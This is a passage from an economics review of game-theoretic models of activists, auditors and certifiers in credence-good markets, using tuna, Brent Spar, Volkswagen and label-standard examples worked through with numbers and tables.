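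Heijnen also considers the case where clean production costs more than dirty production, as it usually does. A clean company can then prove that it is clean by charging a high price, because the lost sales would hurt a dirty company more, since it earns more on each unit. But the price has to be higher than the clean company would otherwise choose, so proof reduces its profit too. The company bears the cost of informing buyers when it is clean, while the activist bears it when the company is dirty. Heijnen finds that the activist informs buyers more efficiently than the company only when the product is probably clean, which is also when buyers least need the information.

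### What the spending has to mean

The argument requires the activist to care at least somewhat about the truth. An activist that hates all tuna fishing, for example, might count every can as a loss of 12, whatever the damage. It would pay up to 3 for a campaign in either case, so buyers couldn't learn anything from its spending. Heijnen rules out such activists by assuming that the activist's concern rises with damage at least as steeply as the buyers' concern does. Real buyers can't assume that about a group they know little about.

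The activist also has to bear the full cost. If a rival company secretly paid half the bill, a campaign that seemed to cost 1.50 would cost the activist only 0.75, and the activist would profit from running it against clean tuna. Donations cause the same problem, since a dramatic campaign may bring in more money than it uses. Buyers would need to see the group's accounts to know whether its public spending had left it any worse off.

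Buyers must also take the spending as a sign that the activist has found something bad. Heijnen's model has another equilibrium in which buyers ignore the activist, which therefore never campaigns. The activist must also have enough money to convince buyers. Heijnen assumes the activist has ample funds, but a small group that found something terrible and could raise only half a million would look the same to buyers as a group that had found nothing.

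### Evidence that others can check

An activist who can prove its claims doesn't need to burn money to be believed. Suppose damage is 2, 3 or 4 with equal chances, and the activist wants buyers to believe the worst. It can prove what it found but can't fake proof. Buyers start with an estimate of 3. If the activist found 4, it shows the proof. Buyers who see no proof then know that damage is 2 or 3 and estimate 2.5, so an activist who found 3 will show its proof too. Buyers can therefore conclude from a lack of proof that damage is 2, which means they learn the truth in every case.

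Buyers should believe an activist's evidence only if somebody can check it and it settles the question they care about. The Earth Island Institute's pictures of dead dolphins couldn't show how many dolphins died per thousand cans, or whether other companies were any better than StarKist. An activist that has filmed a hundred fishing trips can publish only the worst one without faking anything, and buyers can correct for this only if they know how many trips it filmed. So the useful evidence is often dull, such as a full list of inspected boats and the method for choosing them.

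A mixed supervisory board could do some of the checking. Mahenc notes that certification bodies usually answer to boards whose members come from government, industry and environmental groups and have different interests. He thinks it reasonable to expect a balanced board to protect consumers from misleading information. This sounds plausible for a permanent label, but a campaign group that publishes an exposé every few years may have no obvious way to get such a board, or reason to want one.

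### Penalties for false claims

*Regulating Product Communication* argues that public policy can make firms' claims about their products, including credence goods, more credible by making it costlier to lie. The same reasoning should apply to claims about someone else's product.

In Heijnen's example, a false accusation that buyers believed would save the activist 1 million. If a court would detect one false accusation in ten, the penalty would have to be at least 10 million to deter it. Courts also sometimes punish true accusations by mistake. A true accusation saves the activist 3 million, so an activist facing a 10 million penalty would make one only if the risk of wrongful punishment was below 30%.

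That leaves the court a fair amount of room for error, but a group with half a million in the bank can't pay 10 million, so the penalty deters a reckless group less than it should. The cost of defending a true claim against a large company's lawyers may also be enough to silence a careful group. And the court has to find out the truth about a quality that buyers couldn't observe. That requires inspectors or documents, and where those exist, the activist could have published the evidence in the first place.

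### A reputation worth keeping

Heijnen suggests that activists could spend less on campaigns by building a reputation, since they need expensive campaigns only because buyers don't trust them. He doesn't say how they would build one, but readers can use his numbers to work out how much it would be worth.

Suppose an activist judges one product after another, half of them clean, and buyers believe it without a costly campaign. Its average loss per product is 2.50. If it loses their trust, buyers go back to expecting damage of 3 every time, and its average loss rises to 2.67. Trust therefore saves the activist about 0.17 per product, while one successful lie about a clean product gains it 1. If buyers discovered every lie, the activist would stay honest only if it expected to judge at least six more products and never knew which would be the last. If they discovered half of its lies, it would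 need to expect at least twelve.

Trust is worth so little to the activist because it leads buyers to believe the activist's silence as well as its accusations. Silence reassures them, and they buy more clean tuna than a group that objects to every can would like. An activist who counted dirty cans as a loss of 20 would value trust at 0.50 per product, so two further products would be enough to keep it honest. These calculations leave out the trust of journalists, members and donors, so a group that also depends on them has more to lose. Large groups with many campaigns ahead of them should be more careful with facts than a group formed to fight one company.

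An honest activist can lose trust without saying anything false, because industry can damage its reputation. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, in *Merchants of doubt*, model how industry can make policymakers doubt a campaign group. It can suggest that the group may be a radical whose word is worthless rather than a credible moderate, or it can set up an opposing think tank that may itself be radical. Shoppers seem at least as easy to confuse as policymakers, because they have little reason to spend time working out which group to believe.

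### What silence tells buyers

In Heijnen's equilibrium, if buyers know that the activist has investigated, its silence is as informative as its campaign. Buyers conclude from its silence that damage is low, and half of them buy. Heijnen assumes that everybody knows whether the activist is informed. He argues that buyers might see an investigation begin and know that it always reaches a conclusion.

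That is rarely true of tuna. Most shoppers couldn't name the brands that anyone has investigated. The next table shows what buyers should conclude when they hear nothing. It assumes an even chance of low damage at the start and an activist who always campaigns after finding high damage.

| Chance that the activist looked | Chance of low damage after silence | Damage buyers expect | Share of shoppers who buy |
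|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 2.67 | 37.5% |
| 20% | 56% | 2.89 | 35% |
| 5% | 51% | 2.97 | 34% |
| 0% | 50% | 3.00 | 33% |

If an activist has a one in twenty chance of investigating a company, the absence of an exposé should raise a buyer's estimate of the probability that the company behaves well by only about one percentage point. It is especially weak evidence if the company is small or obscure. The activist may also have started an investigation and run out of money, or may still be investigating.

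The activist could fix this by announcing what it checked and what it found, including the good results. But in the one-company model, an activist that would prefer people to buy less will withhold good results, because announcing them increases its loss. If buyers don't know that anyone checked, a third of them buy, and the activist's loss from a clean product is 1.33. If it announces that the product is clean, half of them buy and its loss is 2.

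Good news is more attractive when it can draw buyers away from a dirty rival. The World Wildlife Fund's Dutch fish guide, which Heijnen mentions, tells shoppers which fish to avoid and suggests alternatives. As long as a guide like this lists both, its readers can tell a fish that passed from one that nobody assessed.

### Brent Spar and the honest mistake

In all of these models, the activist knows the truth and only has to decide whether to tell it. But in 1995 Greenpeace made a badly wrong claim that it seems to have believed.

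Shell wanted to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil storage buoy, by sinking it in about 2.5 km of water in the Atlantic, about 250 km west of Scotland. The British government supported the plan. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy for more than three weeks, and drivers across northern Europe boycotted Shell's petrol stations. During the campaign, Greenpeace took its own samples and announced that the buoy still held more than 5,000 tonnes of oil, whereas Shell had put the figure at about 50. Drivers could not check either number. Shell gave up the plan in June 1995.

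Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian firm that Shell commissioned to audit the buoy, later estimated that it contained roughly 75 to 100 tonnes. Shell's figure had been somewhat low, and Greenpeace's had been at least fifty times too high. In September, before the audit came out, Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, wrote to Shell to apologise and explained that the sampling device had been in a pipe leading to the storage tanks, not in the tanks.

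Greenpeace didn't withdraw its main argument that companies shouldn't dump industrial waste in the sea, however much oil the waste contains. It had also announced the false figure only days before Shell gave in, when the boycott was already well under way. So the figure probably didn't decide the outcome, though it can't have hurt the campaign.

The occupation was expensive and uncomfortable, so it ought to persuade people in Heijnen's model, and it was good evidence that Greenpeace meant what it said. But spending more could not show that the sampling device was in the right place. If an activist's tests are wrong one time in ten, and clean and dirty products are equally common, buyers who see a convincing campaign should put the chance of high damage at 90% and expect damage of 3.8, not 4. A group that hopes to find a lot of oil may also be slower to question a high reading than a low one,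 even if it is honest.

It is hard to say how many people trusted Greenpeace less afterwards, but it lost some standing with journalists. That August, British television editors complained at the Edinburgh Television Festival that they had let Greenpeace and its dramatic footage steer their coverage. Critics kept citing the tonnage for years, usually without mentioning that it had come late in the campaign.

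Greenpeace's apology for its mistake gave people some reason to believe it the next time, because when a group corrects its errors, the claims it doesn't correct become more credible. But the reason was weaker because Greenpeace knew that an independent audit was under way and would probably expose the mistake anyway.

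## Models with costly investigation, limited reach and firms that set prices

Greenpeace kept people on the Brent Spar for more than three weeks, and few groups could afford to do that to every company they suspect. In Feddersen and Gilligan's model, investigations are free, every buyer hears the activist's report, and companies can't change their prices in response. Economists have since built models without these assumptions. In those models, an activist can still make companies cleaner, though rarely completely clean, and only at a cost to someone.

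### Why some cheating survives when checks cost money

Suppose the activist pays 3 to check the tuna firm and gains 30 from exposing it if it is dirty. The firm has 100 buyers, half of whom leave if they learn that it is dirty.

| | Activist checks | Activist doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Company is clean | Company earns 800, activist loses 3 | Company earns 800, activist gets 0 |
| Company is dirty | Company earns 500, activist gains 27 | Company earns 1,000, activist gets 0 |

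As in the earlier inspection example, none of these outcomes can last. A company that is certain to be checked goes clean, but the activist stops checking once the company is certain to be clean, so each side has to be unpredictable.

If the company is dirty with probability *d*, a check brings the activist 30*d* on average. A check costs 3, so the activist is willing to make one only if *d* is at least 3/30, and the company therefore has to be dirty one time in ten. The activist checks 40% of the time, the rate at which the company earns 800 whether it is clean or dirty.

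The company is therefore dirty less often when checks cost less. If a check costs 1, the company is dirty one time in thirty. If it costs 15, the company is dirty half the time, and if it costs more than 30, the activist never checks and the company is always dirty.

A bigger boycott makes the company cleaner only if it also makes an exposé worth more to the activist, which it probably does. If all 100 buyers left an exposed company, exposure would cost it 1,000, and the activist would need to check only 20% of the time. But if an exposé were worth no more to the activist than before, the company would still be dirty 10% of the time, because that rate depends on what checks cost the activist and how much the activist values an exposé.

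The activist would do better if it could commit in advance to how often it checks. Without that commitment, it spends 30 on ten checks and finds one dirty company, which is worth 30, so it only breaks even. If it could commit to checking 41% of the time, the company would always be clean, for almost the same spending. But the activist would then be paying for checks that never found anything, and its donors might question the expense. A fund that can be spent only on inspections would make the commitment easier to believe.

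### An activist who would rather not know

Heijnen adds these decisions to his model of a single company with a million shoppers. The company now chooses whether each can does damage of 2 or 4, and it pays a fixed sum to use the cleaner method. The activist decides whether to pay for an investigation, and everybody sees this decision. An informed activist runs a convincing campaign if the tuna is dirty and stays silent if it is clean.

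With the earlier numbers, the company earns 0.50 million if buyers know it is clean and 0.25 million if they know it is dirty. If the activist hasn't investigated, buyers can't tell, and both methods bring in the same revenue. Clean production therefore brings in an extra 0.25 million only when the activist has investigated. If going clean costs 0.10 million, the activist has to investigate at least 40% of the time to make it worthwhile.

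The activist may not want to find out whether the company is clean, since it would have to pay for a campaign whenever it found dirty tuna. Even if it counts a dirty can as a loss of 20 instead of 12, it gains from finding out only when the company is more likely to be clean than dirty. It gains nothing if the company is certain to be clean.

So information is worth most to this activist somewhere in between, and there are two rates of clean production at which an investigation just pays for itself:

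| Cost of an investigation (millions) | Chance of clean production in the better outcome | Chance in the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 54% |

Cheaper investigations make the company cleaner in the better outcome and dirtier in the worse one. In a third outcome, which exists whatever investigations cost, the company is always dirty and the activist never investigates.

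The company, shoppers and the activist all prefer the better outcome to that one. When an investigation costs 0.10 million, the company's profit is 0.38 million instead of 0.25 million, shoppers are better off, and the activist's loss falls from 5 million to about 2.3 million. But none of them can bring this about alone. A company that goes clean while nobody is investigating loses 0.10 million. Heijnen's result also requires both costs to be small and the activist to care much more than shoppers do, so it supports activism under narrower conditions than the simple game does.

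### A company that can refuse

van der Made's activist learns the truth for free but has to pay to tell people. It also faces a company it doesn't fully understand. It doesn't know what clean production would cost, and the company doesn't know how much the activist cares. The oil firm Unocal, for instance, thought it was doing little wrong when it began building a pipeline in Burma in the 1990s and got involved with the ruling junta, while activists saw the matter very differently.

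The game has five stages:

1. Chance decides whether the company's existing technology does damage, what a clean one would cost, and how much the activist cares.
2. If there is damage, the activist asks the company to change. It can spend money at this point to show that it is serious.
3. The company switches to the clean technology or refuses.
4. If it refuses, the activist chooses what share of buyers to inform.
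5. The company sets its price and sells.

Suppose each buyer would pay 1 for a clean can and 1 − θ for one she knows is dirty, where θ measures how much she minds and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Buyers initially believe there is a probability ψ = 0.2 that the can is dirty. Without an activist, the company charges 0.80 and everybody buys, because even the buyer who minds most will pay that much for a can with a 20% chance of being dirty. Its profit is 0.80, since the dirty method costs nothing in this model. If it went clean it could charge 1, so it would switch only if the extra cost were at most 0.20.

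Now suppose the activist's concern α is 0.5, so it counts each dirty can as a loss of 0.5. Telling a share γ of the buyers costs the activist *k*γ²/2, where *k* is 0.8, so reaching half of them costs 0.10 and reaching all of them costs 0.40.

An informed buyer still pays 0.80 for a dirty can if her θ is 0.2 or less. The other 80% of informed buyers stop buying. Telling slightly more buyers therefore saves the activist 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, for each additional buyer, while the cost of reaching one more is 0.8γ. The two are equal when γ is 0.5. In general,

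γ = (α/*k*)(1 − ψ).

So the activist informs half the buyers, 40% of all buyers leave, and the company's profit falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Clean production earns it 1 minus the extra cost, so the highest extra cost at which it goes clean rises from 0.20 to 0.52.

The activist would never inform everyone, even if its campaign were cheaper. Once more than about 86% of buyers know, the company stops pretending that its tuna is clean and cuts the price to 0.50. The remaining buyers can infer from the low price that the tuna is dirty, but half of all buyers still want it at that price, compared with only 31% just below the 86% threshold. Informing a few more people at that point would therefore increase sales of dirty tuna, which doesn't happen in a model with fixed prices.

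### Burning money, and impasses

The company would like to know whether the activist it faces is determined or half-hearted. A half-hearted activist with a concern of 0.25, for example, would inform only a quarter of the buyers and leave the company with a profit of 0.64. The company would then go clean only if doing so cost 0.36 or less, so every activist wants to look determined.

An activist can prove its determination by burning money, the economists' term for spending that only makes sense for someone who cares a lot. Van der Made suggests handing the chief executive an obviously expensive report or turning up with highly paid experts. This spending is meant to convince the company that a large campaign will follow, whereas Heijnen's activist spends to convince buyers that its claim is true.

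Suppose the extra cost of clean production is equally likely to take any value from 0.20 to 1. By looking determined, an activist would win over companies with a cost between 0.36 and 0.52, or one company in five. When a company refuses, the half-hearted activist loses 0.225 through dirty sales and campaign spending, so it would pay up to a fifth of that, 0.045, to look determined. The determined activist loses 0.40, so it would pay up to 0.08. A report that costs 0.045 is therefore enough to tell the two apart.

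The company may still refuse. If clean production would cost it an extra 0.60, it would earn 0.40 by going clean and 0.48 by putting up with the campaign, so it refuses. Van der Made calls this an impasse. The activist has paid for the report and the campaign, the company has lost 40% of its sales, and the remaining buyers still get dirty tuna. With costs spread evenly, a determined activist reaches this impasse 60% of the time.

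Better information wouldn't prevent these fights. If the activist had known that the cost was 0.60, it could have saved the money it spent on the report, but it would still have run the campaign. This is because once the company has refused, informing half the buyers leaves the activist 0.10 better off than doing nothing.

Impasses are also more likely in industries that buyers already distrust. If buyers think there is a 40% chance of damage, the company can charge only 0.60 before the campaign. The campaign then reduces its profit from 0.60 to 0.465, a loss of 0.135 instead of 0.32. The company has less reason to give in because its low price already reflects most of the penalty.

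The model makes testable predictions. Activists will first target the companies in an industry that can change cheaply and move on to harder targets later, so the cost of the changes they demand will rise over time. Companies will give in more often after an expensive investigation, and those that don't will face an especially large campaign.

### When the campaign does more harm than good

van der Made finds that buyers gain on average from the activist and the company loses. He measures total welfare as the buyers' gain plus the company's profit. For a company whose old technology does damage, the numbers are as follows:

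| | Price | Share who buy | Company's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty, no campaign | 0.80 | 100% | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Dirty, half of buyers informed | 0.80 | 60% | 0.48 | −0.14 | 0.34 |
| Clean, at an extra cost of *c* | 1.00 | 100% | 1 − *c* | 0.00 | 1 − *c* |

Buyers in the top row lose 0.30, even though they never find out, because they pay 0.80 for tuna that would be worth only 0.50 to them on average if they knew the truth.

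The campaign makes buyers better off but lowers total welfare. A buyer with a θ of 0.6 benefits from learning the truth, because the dirty can is worth only 0.40 to her and sells for 0.80. But the can costs nothing to make, so the company loses 0.80 from the missed sale while she gains only 0.40. The activist raises welfare only when its threat works and going clean is cheap. In this example, 40% of companies go clean, at an average cost of 0.36, and 60% face a campaign. Average welfare is 0.46, compared with 0.50 without an activist. The success rate would have to be about 53% to break even.

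If the company switches to dolphin-safe fishing, buyers who don't care about dolphins also lose, because the price of tuna rises from 0.80 to 1, which is all it is worth to them.

These welfare calculations leave out the harm to dolphins. If that harm is valued at more than about 0.06 per can, the activist raises welfare, because it reduces dirty sales by 64%. If the activist's spending also counts as a cost, the threshold rises to about 0.23. That is still small for a product that people would pay 1 for, so the claim that activists provide too much information depends heavily on leaving out the harm. Van der Made accepts that a large enough weight on the harm, or on buyers, would reverse this conclusion.

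He also gives an argument for leaving the job to activists. A regulator who wanted the highest total would never inform buyers once the company had refused, since this would lower the total from 0.50 to 0.34. The company knows this, so it would not believe a regulator's threat. The activist cares only about the damage and will carry out its threat, so a regulator might want to delegate the work to it. The companies most likely to give in are also the ones that activists most want to target.

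The assumption that everyone knows immediately when the company switches makes the activist's job easier than it would be in practice. A tuna company that started sparing dolphins would still have to convince people that it had.

### A noisy auditor and an honest price

Mahenc and Volle study that problem with two companies. Each chooses between ordinary and clean production, and nobody else sees the choice. Clean production has a set-up cost and also costs more per unit. Ordinary tuna sells at cost, so it earns no profit. In the case they work through, the extra value buyers place on a clean can is spread evenly from 0 to 3 times the extra unit cost. Below, that extra cost is set to 1 and prices are measured from the price of ordinary tuna.

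If buyers could see the difference, a clean company would charge 2. A third of them would buy, and the company would earn 0.33 per potential buyer before the set-up cost. But a dirty company can also charge 2 and claim to be clean.

High prices sometimes prove quality, because a cheat that already earns a good profit doesn't want to lose customers by charging more. Here, though, the cheat would earn nothing by selling ordinary tuna honestly, so it has no profit to lose by copying the clean company's price. The clean company can prevent the copying only by charging 3, but nobody buys at that price, so no company goes clean.

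An outside auditor changes this, even if it often cannot tell what a company did. In the model, an auditor with 20% accuracy reduces what buyers will pay for a cheat's tuna by 20%. The keenest buyer will then pay 2.40 instead of 3, so a clean company can charge 2.40 and leave the cheat without customers.

| Accuracy of the auditor | Price of clean tuna | Share who buy it | Profit before set-up cost |
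|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 10% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 2.40 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 33% | 2.00 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 33% | 0.33 |

Once the accuracy reaches one third, the clean company can deter the cheat without charging more than it would anyway. *Price Signaling and Quality Monitoring in Markets for Credence Goods* (Mahenc and Volle, 2021) finds the same threshold for any number of companies.

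If the set-up cost is 0.20, an accuracy of 10% is too low for either company to go clean, but 20% is high enough. Usually only one of the two will do it, because two clean companies would compete away the premium and neither would recover its set-up cost. The companies might also choose at random. With an accuracy of a third, each would then go clean 40% of the time, leaving a 36% chance that neither does.

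The result depends on how buyers use the auditor's report. Here every buyer marks down the cheat's tuna a little. A real auditor would more likely catch a cheat some of the time and find nothing the rest. If it caught the cheat one time in three, a dirty company that charged 2 would still sell two times in three, which is better than earning nothing. Buyers couldn't identify the cheat by its price, so something else, such as a fine, would have to deter it.

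Mahenc and Volle give two examples in which monitoring exposed or stopped fraud. One is the French wine trade in the early 1900s, when merchants sold piquette, a drink made from watered-down grape pomace, as wine. The price of wine in the Midi, which had averaged 16 francs per hectolitre in the 1890s, fell to 6 francs in 1904–06. After a growers' revolt in 1907, a new law and related decrees gave a growers' confederation the job of policing the trade, and fraud became almost impossible. This is good evidence for monitoring, but the growers were price-takers and couldn't have signalled anything by price. The confederation also represented people who lost money on every fake bottle, so it had a stronger reason to investigate than an activist with a tight budget.

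Volkswagen could set its own prices but still cheated on emissions tests. Its diesel cars passed the official tests while emitting up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in 2015, based on a study that a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had commissioned the year before. The case fits the claim that prices don't keep companies honest without monitoring, but we can't tell from it whether prices would have kept them honest with monitoring.

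### An activist who pays to confirm good news

Mahenc and Volle's auditor has a fixed accuracy, and nobody in the model pays for it. Volden and Wiseman's activist has to buy its accuracy. A company chooses its quality and sells for one period. The activist then decides how much effort *e* to put into finding out and publicising the truth, and the company sells for another period. The effort can end in three ways:

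- buyers keep their old opinion, with probability 1/*e*
- buyers believe the activist and the activist is wrong, with probability 1/(2*e*)
- buyers believe the activist and the activist is right, the rest of the time

At the lowest possible effort, 2, buyers ignore the activist half the time, and when they listen, the activist is as likely to be wrong as right. At an effort of 6, buyers believe a true report 75% of the time and a false one 8% of the time. An honest company can therefore suffer from an activist's unintentional error, as Shell did over the oil in the Brent Spar.

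This activist wants buyers to know the truth, good or bad. Its loss is *Z* times the gap between what buyers believe and the truth, plus its effort, so *Z* measures its zeal. If buyers initially believe the company is clean with probability *s*, the effort that minimizes the activist's loss is √(*Z*(3 − 2*s*)/2) when the company is clean and √(*Z*(1 + 2*s*)/2) when it is dirty. With *Z* at 48 and *s* at 0.75, the activist's effort is 6 for a clean company and about 7.7 for a dirty one, because buyers' initial belief is further from the truth when the company is dirty.

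Volden and Wiseman's activist still puts in an effort of 6 when the company is certain to be clean, because it gains from confirming good news. A company that faces a zealous activist can therefore stay clean for good. In the inspection game, the activist gains nothing from confirming good news, so it stops checking a clean company, and the company then cheats. Volden and Wiseman's result depends on naive buyers, who stay 75% confident whatever they could work out about the company's incentives. Buyers who understood that the company had every reason to be clean wouldn't need the activist to confirm it, and the activist would stop making the effort.

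If the activist isn't zealous enough, the company is always dirty, and at intermediate levels of zeal it chooses at random whether to be dirty. The thresholds between these cases depend partly on the government, even if it can't enforce anything. An official high standard makes buyers value quality more, so a company has more to lose from a bad report and more to gain from a good one. In the following example, quality is worth 1 to buyers without the standard and 2 with it, and providing it costs the company an extra 0.2. The company cares equally about both periods, and its brand is worth 2 more than its basic production cost.

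| | No high standard | High standard |
|---|---|---|
| Effort that makes the company indifferent | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Company is always dirty if *Z* is below | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Company is always clean if *Z* is above | 16.2 | 8.9 |

If the activist's zeal were 9, the company would always be dirty without the standard, and introducing the standard would make it always clean. A government can therefore help an activist who is able to inspect companies, even if the government can't inspect anything itself.

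In the model, companies are generally easier to influence when their brands are valuable and harder to influence when buyers already trust them, because trusted companies gain more by abusing that trust. Volden and Wiseman think this helps explain why Chipotle set high standards for its meat and admitted when it couldn't meet them, while several timber companies misled buyers about their wood. In 2013, for example, Chipotle served conventionally raised beef during a shortage and told its customers so. Chipotle has a famous name, young customers who care about food, and groups such as the Center for Food Safety watching it. The timber companies had little-known brands and sold largely to builders, who rarely asked where the wood came from. The explanation is plausible, but the two cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't be used to test it.

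### Who pays and who gains

The next table compares these models with Feddersen and Gilligan's. Heijnen's row refers to the version in which the company chooses its technology.

| Model | Who pays for the information | Who hears it | Who sets the price | What companies do | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feddersen and Gilligan | Nobody | All buyers | The market | One or both may go clean | Buyers who care, and sometimes a lone clean company | Companies that lose customers or pay for clean production |
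| Heijnen | The activist, to learn and to campaign | All buyers | The company | Goes clean some of the time, or never | Everyone, in the better outcome | Nobody, compared with a company that is always dirty |
| van der Made | The activist, to look determined and to campaign | As many buyers as the activist chooses | The company | Goes clean if that is cheap, otherwise accepts a campaign | Buyers on average | The company, and buyers who don't mind the damage |
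| Mahenc and Volle | Nobody in the model | All buyers, imperfectly | The companies | One goes clean, or each does so at random | Buyers who value clean goods, and a lone clean company | A company that pays to go clean and finds that its rival did too |
| Volden and Wiseman | The activist, through its effort | More effort convinces buyers more often | The company, through how much it sells | Clean, dirty or random, depending on the activist's zeal | Clean companies that get a true report | Exposed companies, and clean ones that get a false report |

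When companies set prices, good news about a product can make its buyers pay more. *Championing and shaming in a credence good market* (Volle and González, 2023) compares an activist who certifies good companies (championing) with one who exposes bad ones (shaming) when the seller is a monopoly. If good and bad sellers would otherwise charge the same price, buyers and good sellers both gain from an inquiry, and both prefer championing when good sellers are rare.

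Suppose that one company in ten is clean and the activist can identify half of whichever kind it looks for. If it looks for dirty companies, buyers should raise their estimate that a company it doesn't name is clean from 10% to only 18%. If it looks for clean companies instead, buyers can be sure that any company it certifies is clean.

But Volle and González also find that championing can leave the buyer worse off if it happens before the company sets its price. Suppose a shopper pays 6 for a can that might be clean or dirty and is worth 7 to her on average, so she gains 1. If an activist first certifies the can as clean, it is worth 10 to her, but the company can take nearly all of the benefit by charging 9.80, and she gains only 0.20.

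## How the certifier's aims shape the standard it sets

This report has so far treated companies as either clean or dirty, but a certifier also has to decide how clean a company must be to qualify. A dolphin-safe label could require boats to kill no dolphins, or just fewer than they used to. Certifiers run by activists, a business or an industry club would each set a different standard.

### Four companies and three certifiers

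The following hypothetical example doesn't come from any of the papers. Four tuna companies, A to D, can each choose a quality *s*, where 0 means ordinary dirty fishing. Reaching *s* costs a company *t* × *s*², and *t* is 1 for A, 1.25 for B, 2.5 for C and 5 for D. Buyers see only whether a company has the label, and they pay a premium of *s* for a label whose standard is *s*. No company goes beyond the standard, because buyers wouldn't notice.

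A company breaks even when *s* = *ts*², or at a standard of 1/*t*. If companies join whenever they at least break even, A will accept any standard up to 1, B up to 0.8, C up to 0.4 and D up to 0.2.

An activist who wants as much total quality as possible, and charges nothing, compares these four standards:

| Standard | Who joins | Total quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | A and B | 1.6 |
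| 0.4 | A, B and C | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | All four | 0.8 |

It sets 0.8.

A certifier that wants fees, and charges everyone the same, can charge no more than its least willing customer has left after its costs. That amount is *s* − *ts*², which is largest when *s* is 1/(2*t*). If the certifier aims for A and B, it should therefore set a standard of 0.4. B then has 0.4 − 1.25 × 0.16 = 0.2 left, so the certifier can charge each company 0.2 and collect 0.4 in total. It would collect 0.25 by aiming for A alone, 0.3 for three companies and 0.2 for all four. Aiming for A and B brings in the most, so the certifier sets 0.4, and total quality is 0.8.

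A club run by the companies sets the standard that maximizes its members' total profit. If A, B and C join, they collect 3*s* and spend 4.75*s*² in total, so their profit peaks at about 0.47 when *s* is 3/9.5, or about 0.32. Members would earn at most 0.44 in total under a standard strict enough to keep C out, and at most 0.41 under one loose enough to let D in. The club therefore sets the standard at 0.32, and total quality is about 0.95.

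The activist and the certifier that collects fees certify the same two companies, but those companies provide twice the quality under the activist. An outsider can therefore learn very little about how strict a label is from the number of companies that have it.

Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, model a market with a great many companies, whose costs nobody else can observe. A stricter standard gets more from every company that stays but drives some away, and an activist raises it until the two effects balance. An industry association also considers what the standard costs the companies that stay, which favors a less strict one. Fischer and Lyon prove that the activist always sets the stricter standard if the distribution of costs is log-concave, a mild condition that the uniform and normal distributions both meet. A government that cared about both profits and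 the environment would set a standard between the two.

B makes no profit at the activist's standard of 0.8, though, so it would leave if its costs were any higher. If its *t* were 1.3 instead of 1.25, for example, its exit would cut total quality from 1.6 to 0.8. An activist who isn't sure of the companies' costs would do better to ask for 0.75.

### Selling certificates that reveal almost nothing

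The fee-taker in the example at least makes companies improve. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) models certifiers that examine sellers and then choose what to tell buyers. Sellers' quality is fixed in the model, so certification cannot raise it. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

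In a simple example, four sellers have cans worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 to buyers. The certifier gives its label to any can worth at least 2, which is all of them, and charges 3. Buyers will pay 5 for a can with the label, the average of the four. They assume that a can without it is the worst kind and pay 2. The label raises each seller's price by 3, so every seller buys it and the certifier collects 12. Buyers learn nothing from the label because every can has it, and sellers pay for it to avoid being the only one without it.

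If the certifier published exact values for the same flat fee, the seller of the worst can would never pay. The certifier could charge 3 to the sellers of the cans worth 6 and 8, because buyers would pay only 3 for an uncertified can, the average of 2 and 4. That would bring in 6, and no other fee would bring in more.

Regulators have tried to improve credit ratings by changing how agencies charge. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, agencies commonly charged more for better ratings, and reformers wanted flat fees paid in advance. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a flat fee doesn't reduce what a monopoly certifier can earn. In the example, the certifier could publish every exact value and charge the four sellers 0, 2, 4 and 6, for a total of 12. With a flat fee, it earns the same 12 by telling buyers less. So a rule meant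 to make ratings more honest can make them vaguer. But Pollrich and Strausz leave out certifiers that give better grades than sellers deserve, which was the regulators' concern, so their result doesn't settle whether the reform was a good idea.

Lizzeri's certifier also needs buyers to think badly of any seller without a label. If no seller bought a label and buyers drew no conclusion from that, all four cans would sell for 5 and the certifier would earn nothing. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) examines how much a certifier can be sure of earning whichever outcome arises. The certifier can secure more by splitting the information into pieces and selling them separately, and its best tests reveal the true value in the limit.

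Other changes to the model also lead the certifier to disclose more. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, the seller of the 8 gets only 5 for it, so would pay a rival certifier up to 3 for an exact certificate. Quesada and Peyrache (2003), in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, find that when buyers dislike risk, a monopoly certifier discloses everything above a certain quality and nothing below it.

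The most important change for studying whether certification makes companies behave better is to let sellers choose their quality. A label that every seller gets would then give none of them a reason to improve, and the certifier would have little to charge for. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier raises quality, but not to the level sellers would choose if buyers could observe quality directly. The four tuna companies fit this pattern. If buyers could see each company's exact quality, the companies would choose 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 1.2, compared with 0.8 under the fee-taker.

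Fischer and Lyon don't think Lizzeri's model suits environmental labels, because the activist groups that run them are usually close to bankruptcy and aren't collecting the industry's profits. Their objection is fair about what these groups want, but a nearly bankrupt group that depends on fees from the companies it certifies can't easily afford to turn many of them away.

### An activist's label against a commercial one

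*Public, private and nonprofit regulation for environmental quality* (Bottega and De Freitas, 2009) considers a market with only one producer, which can certify its product with an environmental group or a for-profit certifier, either of which may advertise its label. The paper compares both arrangements with a legal minimum standard and finds that a private certifier leaves less for the government to do, and that advertising strengthens this effect. Fischer and Lyon explain the role of advertising: if a group can persuade shoppers to pay for labelled products, the market for substandard ones may disappear, making rules against them unnecessary.

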